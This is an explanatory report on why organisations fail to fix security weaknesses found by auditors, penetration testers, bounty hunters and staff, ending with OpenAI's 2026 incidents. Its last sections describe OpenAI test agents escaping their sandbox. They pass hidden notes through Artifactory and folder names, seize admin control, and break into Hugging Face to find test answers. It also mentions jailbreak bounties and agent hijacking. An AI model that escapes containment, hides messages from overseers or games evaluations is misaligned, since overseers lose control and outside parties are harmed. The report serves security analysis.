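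Some delay was also justified. GAO points out that a faulty update could be catastrophic for a missile but only a nuisance for an e-mail system. Officials on one programme were supposed to install updates within 21 days, but testing them could take months. Other weapons can be updated only when they return to particular places. In such cases c, the cost of the fix, includes the risk that the fix itself will do harm.

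### Airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests airport security by trying to sneak guns and simulated bombs past its own screeners. In 2015 it set up a special process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that TSA inspectors had submitted nine such weaknesses to this process by September 2018, and that the agency had formally resolved none of them. Officials sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office should begin the work. TSA had still closed none of them when GAO (2019) checked again in June 2019.

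TSA may have made some partial repairs, since GAO counted only weaknesses that had completed the process. But the Homeland Security inspector general's office, which runs its own covert tests, found something similar. The *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), given to a House committee that June, says TSA had agreed with all eight recommendations from one set of tests and had completed one.

GAO blamed the slow process partly on a lack of deadlines. TSA responded in 2019 with new rules that give a committee 60 days to choose an office to lead each repair and have a plan ready. An executive sponsors the repair, the agency reviews progress every quarter, and overdue cases go to a group that includes the head of the agency.

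GAO marked its recommendations on this as implemented once TSA had adopted the rules. That confirms the rules exist, but not that TSA repaired the nine weaknesses. Only a later count or another covert test would show whether the deadlines helped.

### Bogdan Dzakovic and the red team before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TSA's predecessor in this work, had its own red team, which staged mock attacks at major airports. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, accused the agency of suppressing the team's findings. In the *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), given to the commission investigating the September 11 attacks, he said that the team had got past airport security up to 90% of the time and that officials had sometimes ordered it not to write up what it found.

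The Village Voice reported that the testers succeeded in 446 of 450 attempts at San Francisco by 1998 and in all 13 attempts at Frankfurt in 1996. There is no official confirmation of these numbers, so they are weaker evidence than the auditors' counts. According to the newspaper, the FAA's security chief was so embarrassed that he ordered the group to end its mission, leaving the airlines to improve security. Dzakovic then bypassed his supervisors and wrote to the head of the agency, Jane Garvey, to warn of a "potential tidal wave" of terrorist attacks.

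Dzakovic took his complaint to the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees. In February 2002 the Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, found a substantial likelihood that he had revealed an abuse of authority and a danger to public safety. Under the law, she sent the matter to the Secretary of Transportation, who assigned his department's inspector general to investigate.

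A year later, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the results to the President and Congress, and announced that they confirmed "gross mismanagement" of the red team and a resulting danger to the public. This finding was less serious than Dzakovic's allegation that officials deliberately covered up test results that reflected badly on the airlines. It also cannot show that acting on the tests would have stopped the hijackers.

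Dzakovic had permission for every mock attack he led, and he still worked for the government, at TSA, when the Special Counsel announced the result. His case suggests that permission to run a test does not always include permission to report an unwelcome result. If officials did protect the airlines, the case also fits Anderson and Moore's argument about incentives, because the airlines would have had to bear the inconvenience of tighter security while passengers and the public faced most of the danger.

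In most of these government cases, managers did not dispute that the weakness was real. They lacked money or skilled staff, had never seen the finding, or thought somebody else was dealing with it. A more dramatic break-in would not have solved those problems. The main exception is the weapons officials who called the tests unrealistic.

### Why 86% and 52% can both be right

Companies that sell penetration tests have records of far more findings. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, analyses the records of one such company, Cobalt. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years. The typical organization resolved 86% of its high-risk findings, but the overall resolution rate was only 52%, and these figures seem hard to reconcile.

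The 86% is the median of the rates Cyentia calculated for each organization, so an organization with five findings counts as much as one with 500. The 52% is a pooled rate, the share of all findings that were fixed, so a client with 500 findings counts 100 times as much as one with five.

Suppose there are ten firms. Nine of them fix almost everything, and the other has a great many findings and fixes few of them.

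| | Findings | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine firms | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Tenth firm | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| All ten together | 190 | 99 | 52% |

The median firm fixes 90% of its findings, but only 52% of findings across all firms get fixed. The 90% describes a typical firm, while the 52% is the chance that a finding picked at random from all firms has been fixed.

The example exaggerates how concentrated unfixed findings are, since the tenth firm has 82 of the 91. Wade Baker, a co-founder of Cyentia, looked for firms like that and explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026) that no small group of organizations held most of the unresolved findings. Large backlogs were more widely spread.

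That can produce the same result. For example, if 60 of 100 firms each fix nine of their ten findings and the other 40 each fix 16 of their 40, the median is still 90%. The pooled rate is 1,180 of 2,200, or 54%, although no firm has more than about 2% of the unfixed findings. Baker found that most firms with hundreds or thousands of findings fixed only some of them. But the groups overlapped a good deal, so a firm with many findings did not always have a low rate.

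There is also some doubt about which findings the 52% covers. Cyentia applies it to all findings in its summary, and Cobalt calls it the "total resolution rate" in *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), but Baker describes a pooled rate of about 50% for high-risk findings alone. The previous edition, the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), does not settle the matter, as it reports that clients had resolved 48% of all findings but 69% of serious ones.

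I think the 52% most likely covers findings of every severity, because it is close to the 48% Cyentia gave for all findings a year earlier. If so, weighting explains only part of the gap between 86% and 52%, and the rest comes from clients choosing to leave minor findings unfixed, which can be sensible. The pooled rate for high-risk findings would then be between Baker's 50% and the earlier 69%.

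Even 86% leaves a typical organization with about one high-risk finding in seven still open. An attacker may need only one.

### How long the repairs take

Cobalt prefers to measure speed by half-life, which its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) defines as the number of days an organization needs to fix half its findings, counting those it has not fixed yet. A more familiar measure, the average time to a fix, leaves out the unfixed ones. A firm that fixes two of its ten findings in five days each and leaves the other eight open has an average of five days, which looks excellent even though the firm has not reached its half-life.

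For high-risk findings, the fastest tenth of organizations had a half-life of 10 days and the slowest tenth had one of 249 days. If both groups made repairs at a steady rate, the fast organizations would have 12.5% of their high-risk findings open after 30 days, and the slow ones 92%. The gap looks large because this compares the two extremes. Still, Pentagon auditors warned in 2026 that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours, so the slow organizations' delay is dangerous.

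The median time Cobalt's clients took to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024, but the share of serious findings they resolved at all stayed roughly the same for years. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days, compared with 27 days for those with 100 or fewer. The slower pace at large organizations fits the government audits, in which reports often failed to reach the person who could make the repair.

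Executives seem to be more optimistic about repairs than the staff who do the work. In a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners for the 2026 edition, 57% of top executives said their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners. Among practitioners, 77% agreed that meeting the deadlines was a struggle, compared with only 37% of executives.

The executives and practitioners did not necessarily work for the same organizations, so their answers do not prove that executives are wrong about their own companies. But the test records are more consistent with the practitioners' answers. The median organization took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while Cobalt reports that many aim for seven. An executive who thinks repairs are on time has little reason to pay for more of them, and seeing another weakness demonstrated would not show her that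 last year's findings are still unresolved.

### Tests of AI systems

Clients are least likely to fix serious findings in applications built on AI and large language models. They resolved 21% of these findings according to the 2025 edition and 38% according to the 2026 edition, the lowest rate for any type of test in both editions. Testers also rated 32% of findings in these applications high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

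Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, told TechIntelPro that many of the problems lie inside the language models, which clients often cannot repair because another company supplies them. Domain owners in the nameserver trial had a similar difficulty when they had to ask a provider to make the change. A company that trains its own model could not blame a supplier, though it might not know how to remove the flaw.

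Timing may also matter, because AI applications are fairly new and clients have probably had less time to fix these findings than those from older kinds of test. Some of the rise from 21% to 38% could therefore come from clients fixing old findings rather than responding better to new ones.

### What a "resolved" finding may still leave open

Cobalt has a commercial interest in the results because it sells continuous testing. It mainly advises organizations to test continuously as part of an organized programme, citing as evidence that those with such programmes are 4.5 times as likely as others to resolve critical findings within three days (45% compared with 10%).

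Organized programmes may well help, since they can give each finding an owner and a deadline. But Cobalt did not assign programmes to its clients at random, and an organization that runs one may also have a larger budget, newer software, better engineers or a board that worries about security, any of which could speed up repairs. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) says that strategy and performance are "intricately linked", which is fair, but the link could run in either direction, because a team that already fixes things quickly will find it easier to run tests all year.

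Cobalt's clients also chose to pay for a test, so their resolution rates are probably higher than those after uninvited demonstrations. Some clients may not have been keen to learn about their weaknesses, since 40% of organizations in the 2026 edition tested primarily for compliance. The data also lack an untested comparison group, so an unknown number of the repairs would have happened without a test.

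The word "resolved" can also cover a fix that is narrow or does not work. AppSec Labs (2026), another testing company, published records of its retests, in which it repeats an attack to check a repair. Between October 2021 and August 2026 it reported 4,956 findings, and clients submitted 1,237 claimed fixes for retesting. It reached a definite verdict on 1,159 of these, and 307 (26.5%) had failed. Of those 307 weaknesses, 176 were unfixed and 131 were only partly fixed.

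Most partial repairs stopped only the attack the testers had demonstrated. The testers would exploit a missing permission check on one page and report that neighbouring pages lacked the same check, but the client's developers would fix only the first page. In other cases, the developers blocked the exact message the testers had sent, and a slightly different one would still get through. When the developers repeated the attack from the report, it no longer worked, so they reasonably thought they had finished. The colonel at Oak Ridge made a similar mistake when he changed the combinations Feynman might have seen.

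A demonstration can therefore encourage a narrow fix because it is so specific. It gives the person making the repair a convincing example to work on, and they may fix that example instead of the underlying problem.

AppSec Labs also sells tests, and its data on fixes come only from clients who asked for a retest. Few did, even though retests were free and usually took about five hours. The median client sent back 19% of its findings for retesting, and 28 clients with at least ten findings sent back none. In the company's experience, this depended on whether the original agreement included a retest. Testers confirmed fixes for only 846 of the 4,956 findings (17%), though clients probably repaired many other weaknesses without telling anyone.

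## Reports from outsiders: bug bounties and the 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that offers a bug bounty lets anyone who follows its published rules try to break in and earn money for succeeding. It doesn't choose who attacks it or when, as it would if it hired testers. Unlike Feynman or Schwartz, a bounty researcher has permission before she starts and knows that the company has set aside money for reports of flaws, but she has no promise that anyone will fix what she finds.

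### How a bounty works

Suppose a student suspects that an online shop lets customers see each other's invoices. She first reads the scope, the part of the shop's rules that lists which systems people may test and what they must not do. If the invoices are in scope, she opens two accounts of her own and confirms that one can see the other's invoice. She sends the shop a report with steps its staff can repeat. Anthropic pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce. It also requires researchers to open their test accounts with a special e-mail address, which helps its staff investigate and confirm reports.

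Next, the shop's staff or an outside platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, whether somebody has already reported it and how much harm it could do. If the report passes, engineers work on a fix. The shop pays the student before or after the repair, usually more for a more serious flaw. The two sides also settle whether and when she may publish her findings.

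The company decides what the bounty covers, whether a report is valid, how much to pay and when to fix the flaw. The student can put pressure on the company mainly by publishing the finding.

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, the maximum reward was $20,000, but Fortune (2023) found that most early rewards were between $200 and $300, with a single payment of $6,500. OpenAI accepted or rejected reports within two hours on average, but that figure doesn't include the time taken to fix the flaws. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI later raised the maximum to $100,000 and added continuous testing by an outside red team.

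### How many repairs start with a bounty?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the flaws that Chrome's developers patched and announced in that period, and 24% of Firefox's. The cost of both programmes compared well with that of employing full-time security researchers.

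These percentages cover only flaws that the developers fixed, so they can't show how many reports led to no fix. The developers might also have found some of the same flaws themselves a little later. Browser makers can deliver patches unusually easily, because they can send them to nearly all their users automatically. A company that has to persuade each customer to install a patch, or to switch off a popular feature, has more reason to set a report aside.

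### What a deadline adds

A researcher can put pressure on a slow company by reporting a flaw privately and saying that she will publish the details after a set period, such as 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. Publication makes the company bear more of the loss, because customers can see who left the flaw open, but attackers can also read the details, which makes an attack more likely.

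*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a company with a 2% daily chance of releasing a patch, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the median wait from 34 days to 14. The disclosed flaws weren't a random sample, so part of the difference may reflect the flaws themselves. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws.

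Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, sets the best-known deadline. It normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Schoen counted 376 flaws reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The companies had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and refused to fix 14, and 11 were still open. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier.

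That is much better than the 52% resolution rate for all findings in Cobalt's penetration tests, but the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Project Zero reports serious flaws, explains them expertly and writes mostly to large software companies with staff who do little but fix such flaws. A fair test of the deadline would compare companies that were given one with companies that weren't.

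In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security compared the flaws it had identified publicly with those it had reported privately. It had found dozens in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that all five of the public flaws had fixes, while many of the private ones were still waiting for them. The comparison seems to favour publicity, but the fixes may have led to the publicity, because researchers commonly hold back the details until a fix exists. The private reports may also have been more recent.

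From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will give companies 30 days instead of 90 to repair serious flaws that its Claude models find in their software, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic is shortening the deadline because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

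If the chance of an attacker finding a flaw independently is 0.2% a day, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.998⁹⁰, or about 16%. At 1% a day, it is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. Waiting therefore becomes much more dangerous as attackers get better tools. But a 30-day deadline helps only if companies can meet it. If a company needs 60 days to fix a flaw, publication on day 30 gives attackers full instructions a month before the patch is ready.

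The new deadline applies to companies that receive reports from Anthropic. Bureau of AI points out that the deadline does not cover flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic.

### Silence, scope and secrecy

Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 bounty hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. The most serious problems the hunters reported were poor communication, such as unanswered messages, and disputes with companies, while scope most distinguished one programme from another. People who had given up in frustration were presumably less likely to take part, so the survey may understate the communication problems.

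A company can have good reasons to leave some systems out of scope. It can't give strangers permission to attack a supplier's servers, and a clumsy test of a live payment system could hurt customers. But attackers ignore the scope, so a flaw outside it can be just as dangerous. If the company calls a report of such a flaw out of scope, it can avoid paying for the report and may feel less obliged to act on it. Microsoft told Harris that the flaw he reported did not cross a "security boundary", which had much the same effect.

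Some bounties also require secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find a single prompt that bypassed the model's safeguards on all five of a set of biology questions. OpenAI required participants in similar bounties in 2025 to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend here because a working prompt could help someone make a biological weapon. But a researcher who can't publish loses her main means of pressure, and outsiders have to trust that OpenAI fixed what she found.

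### More reports than anyone can read

All of this assumes that somebody at the company has time to read the report. AI tools have made that less likely, because they let people produce convincing reports in minutes, whether or not the flaw exists.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. In *The End of the curl Bug-Bounty* (2026), he wrote that fewer than 5% of reports since the start of 2025 had described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. If each report takes two hours to check, staff spend about 13 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports are real and 40 hours when 5% are. Google also paused some open-source reports in 2026.

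Real flaws add to the burden of false reports. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find weaknesses in important software with AI, has verified at least 129,000 flaws. If each took one engineer one working day to repair, repairing them all would take about 500 engineers a year, and many maintainers of free software are volunteers.

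Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends bug reports that a model has written and no person has reviewed, but only to open-source projects that sign up for them, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). The company's disclosure deadline does not apply to these reports.

The flood of AI-written reports makes a working demonstration more valuable to the people who triage them. A written warning used to show at least that someone had taken the trouble to write it. Now a model can write a hundred, so maintainers need another way to pick out the real ones. One way is to require steps that staff can repeat, as Anthropic does. This doesn't reduce the backlog of genuine flaws, and it will work less well as AI models get better at producing working attacks.

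### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

AI developers have a further problem with scope, because their products can do harm without any ordinary software flaw. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate safety bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they don't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. For example, a researcher can report that an outsider's text hijacks somebody's AI agent and makes it leak private data, but must show that this works at least half the time. The bounty needs a threshold because a model may behave badly on one attempt and well on the next.

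OpenAI has also let government specialists test its products more closely than a bounty hunter could. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other sites. At first the product's other protections seemed to make the flaws useless, but CAISI then built an attack that got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

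This case comes closer than most to showing what a demonstration adds to a warning. A report on the two flaws alone would have left OpenAI with a plausible reason to wait, which the working attack removed. However, OpenAI had invited CAISI, the account is OpenAI's own, and the company had good reason to act quickly for a government partner. It also controlled the product, unlike many of Cobalt's clients.

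The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same year and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its automatic filters on the attacks. The institute then tested the strengthened safeguards again. Few ordinary bounties include this step, although AppSec Labs' retests suggest it is worthwhile.

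### Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic

In 2026 two small security companies used AI models to get into two of the largest AI developers. Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July and published its account in September. Cathedral announced in October that it had entered Anthropic's business systems.

| | Hacktron at OpenAI | Cathedral at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Under 72 hours | Under 12 hours, by Cathedral's account |
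| What the researchers reached | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository | Some sales, HR and IT systems, with pay details and internal messages |
| First response | OpenAI fixed its part in about 14 hours | Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| What the company objected to | Testing of a forum outside the bounty's scope | Breaches of the bounty rules and exaggeration of the risk |

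*Hacking OpenAI*, Hacktron's account, is by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), whose real names are Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. They combined a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse software, with another in OpenAI's sign-in system, which let them into the accounts of employees who had logged in to the forum. One employee's account was connected to OpenAI's internal code. To prove this, they used the account to propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped. Bradbury (2026) notes in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that they deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information.

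According to the Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh and colleagues entered the repository before they reported anything. In their own timeline, they sent a first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on July 25 and proposed the change between 13:30 and 15:30. They then updated the report and wrote directly to friends at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49 that evening, a Saturday.

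OpenAI received a warning in the morning and a demonstration in the afternoon, and it had a fix by night. These events were too close together to tell how much the demonstration contributed to the fix. The first report already described a serious flaw that the researchers had confirmed, and engineers may have been working on it before the proposed change appeared. The messages to friends may have helped as well.

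OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on September 1. It said that its rules had explicitly excluded the forum, and that the money was for the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI's disclosure policy invites research by hackers "acting in good faith", so the company had to decide how to treat people who seemed to act in good faith but had gone outside the rules. Like Hacktron, Schwartz kept testing after the first success, in his case to get better figures. But Hacktron reported before going further and stopped after one harmless change.

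Cathedral's case is more contentious. The company says its AI agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other firms. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached pay and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems but said the agents had not reached its source code, its customers' conversations with Claude, or its most sensitive asset, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The intrusion did expose some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

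Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about whether Cathedral had permission. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorized disclosure programme. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke its bounty rules and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. But by its own account, its agents reached private messages and salaries, while Hacktron took care not to read the data it could access. CISA's model policy for government agencies would require a researcher to stop on reaching sensitive data.

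Anthropic also disputes how easy the break-in was. According to its account, as reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the suppliers' software only after that failed. If that is right, the 12 hours exclude the days of failed attempts. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic's statement does not specify how much the monitoring missed, or whether "the same day" means the day of the first alarm or of the report.

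Both sides had money at stake. Cathedral was months old, and a famous victim was good advertising. Tangermann reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies had hired it. Anthropic was about to go public and had reason to play down the intrusion. Both versions are hard to check because the suppliers and the flaws remained unnamed.

### How far did the repairs go?

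OpenAI's fix closed the route that Hacktron had used. It may also have been somewhat broader, because a correction to the sign-in system could protect everyone who logged in to the forum. To go further, OpenAI would need to review every other outside service that accepts an OpenAI login and how much internal code an intruder can reach through one employee's account, but the published timeline includes neither review.

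Discourse went further. It had a patch ready by Monday, two days after the report, and also began processing uploaded images in a sandbox, an isolated part of the system where a malicious file can do less damage. This is a broad fix because the sandbox should also limit the harm from future flaws of this kind. Organizations that run Discourse on their own machines still had to rebuild their installations to be safe.

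The flaw was in a small image-processing library that Discourse had not written. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without describing the change as a security repair. Debian, which packages the library for many other programs, had not passed the change on. When a fix is silent, people downstream may not know they need it. In 2025 Project Zero named this problem the "upstream patch gap". Hacktron later traced the same library through Slack, Meta and GitHub products, and Bradbury writes that the bug affected dozens of major services. One demonstration at OpenAI may therefore have led to more repairs elsewhere than at OpenAI itself.

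Anthropic's known response was to cut off the intruder's access. That is the right first step, but like the Oak Ridge colonel's new combinations, it deals with the person who got in rather than the flaw. To fix the flaw, the suppliers would have to repair their software and Anthropic would have to check that they had. Anthropic could also limit what each supplier's product can reach, which would be a broad fix because other products will eventually have flaws too. Neither Tangermann nor Chowdhary reports such a change, but both wrote within two days of the announcement, when Anthropic could hardly have finished one.

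### Publicity, and no job to lose

Hacktron and Cathedral could speak publicly about what they had done. The Washington Post published an account of Cathedral's break-in, quoting an unnamed Trump administration official who said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could get in, the Chinese might not be far behind. An employee who took the same Slack messages to a newspaper would probably breach a confidentiality agreement and lose their job, and the company could present the disclosure as a leak.

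An outsider has no job at the company to lose, and may gain work. A banner above Pedhapati's article *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, on Hacktron's website, says that OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. The banner is undated, so the partnership may not have resulted from the break-in, but OpenAI did not treat the researchers as permanently untrustworthy. An employee who went outside the rules in the same way would have to deal with a manager, a disciplinary process and colleagues who might not want to work with them.

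Outsiders still face legal risks, and some site operators in the notice trials threatened to sue researchers who had only sent polite e-mails. Outsiders also have more reason than most employees to exaggerate. A security company sells more if its findings sound alarming, and it may prefer a famous target to a neglected system where a flaw would do more harm.

Employees have some advantages over outsiders because they know which systems matter, who can repair them and whether an earlier fix has lasted. Hacktron's researchers had a formal channel, a serious flaw to report and proof that it could be exploited, but they still messaged friends inside OpenAI to make sure somebody looked at it.

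## Staff warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees spent years warning the company's leaders that its security was weak, but no public account describes any of them demonstrating this by breaking into a system. OpenAI made its largest known security changes only after July 2026, when its own AI models broke into another company. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, who say the company was punishing them for speaking up.

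### Warnings from before ChatGPT to 2026

OpenAI staff had begun to raise security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had warned top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

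One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. An engineer who needed the code for ChatGPT's payment page, for example, could also read technical details of unrelated projects, and so could anyone who stole her password. The repository's size and complexity might once have slowed an intruder down, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

Some employees left these conversations thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In the simple model of a manager's decision, his claim means that *c*, the cost of a fix, includes the time a company loses to its competitors.

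OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in security. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository does not contain the model weights. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources both said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The warnings may have led to this change, but Reuters does not say when or why OpenAI made it.

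Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known employee to lose his job in this period. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that OpenAI was badly unprepared for foreign spies seeking its model weights and key research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders mostly told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent the memo to some board members. He said leaders were unhappy about this and he got a formal warning for it.

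OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, the official reason was that he had leaked information by sending three outside researchers a document on preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed the sensitive material first and that staff often asked outsiders for comments this way. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

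The two sides agree that he raised concerns but disagree about whether he lost his job because of them. If his account is right, colleagues thanked him for the memo, but he was reprimanded for it after the board saw it. That is what one would expect if managers find criticism more threatening when it has an audience, even when the critic hasn't broken into anything.

Two other employees e-mailed top executives months before the July 2026 break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the same story, adds that the company took no extra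 precautions, according to the employees. It also describes staff asking about flaws in the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognized that it needed to move faster. The newspaper's reporters had seen the e-mails, so this evidence is stronger than unnamed sources' memories. In their reported answer, the executives did not dispute that monitoring was poor. They were worried about the release date, and more convincing proof of the weakness would not have given them more time.

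### The agents' break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI later published a technical report on what went wrong. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, an internal service they could still use to fetch software.

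| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes in Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory and probed the internal network | Responders traced an alarm to the test and advised that it could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Blocked the known routes, removed a shared password and resumed testing |
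| July 8–9 | Found a new way to leave notes and another flaw that led to the internet | Missed the new activity |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for test answers | Still had not noticed |
| July 19–21 | | Noticed suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and announced the incident |

By June 27, OpenAI's responders could see agents using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network. This was much better evidence than an e-mail, but they still let the test run. The agents were only trying to complete their tasks, and nobody had planned their activity as a demonstration. An employee who staged one that week would have shown the company something it had already seen.

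OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 mostly just blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, and within three days agents had found another. Instead of leaving notes in the text of files, they now wrote them in folder names. AppSec Labs often found similar partial repairs in its retests.

One OpenAI team had seen the agents' notes in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about them or grasp their importance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner.

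The technical report partly supports the two employees who had complained about monitoring. It concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products would have recognized the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but they were not running during the tests. Switching off a filter that blocks attacks makes sense when measuring how well a model attacks, but a monitor that only alerts people need not affect the score. Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, however, because the alarm on June 27 worked and people decided not to stop the test.

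### What OpenAI changed from August to November

Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. In August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI said 25% of its product engineers took part in its first company-wide security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Both accounts probably describe the same effort.

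OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes that sprint as an internal "code red", with more than 250 people working on over 100 service areas. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI began by collecting existing findings into one backlog, so it probably already knew about many of the 53. If so, teams fixed them because they now had the time and instructions to do so.

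The sprint also shows why managers may discount a list of suspected weaknesses. OpenAI found that 37% of the findings were duplicates, and it could reproduce only 19.5% in a running system. Some of the findings it could not reproduce may still have been real, since the test setup did not always work. Reproducing a flaw is a sort of routine, authorized demonstration that helps engineers decide what to repair first.

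Later checks found that some fixes were in the code but had not reached every machine that needed them. OpenAI then expanded its checks on completed fixes, which is closer to lasting change than making many fixes at once.

The August work did not solve the containment problem. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in September that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. The company stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Since then it has run its most advanced training without live internet access and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. These changes are broader than blocking one flaw in Artifactory, but a few weeks is too short to tell whether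 they will last.

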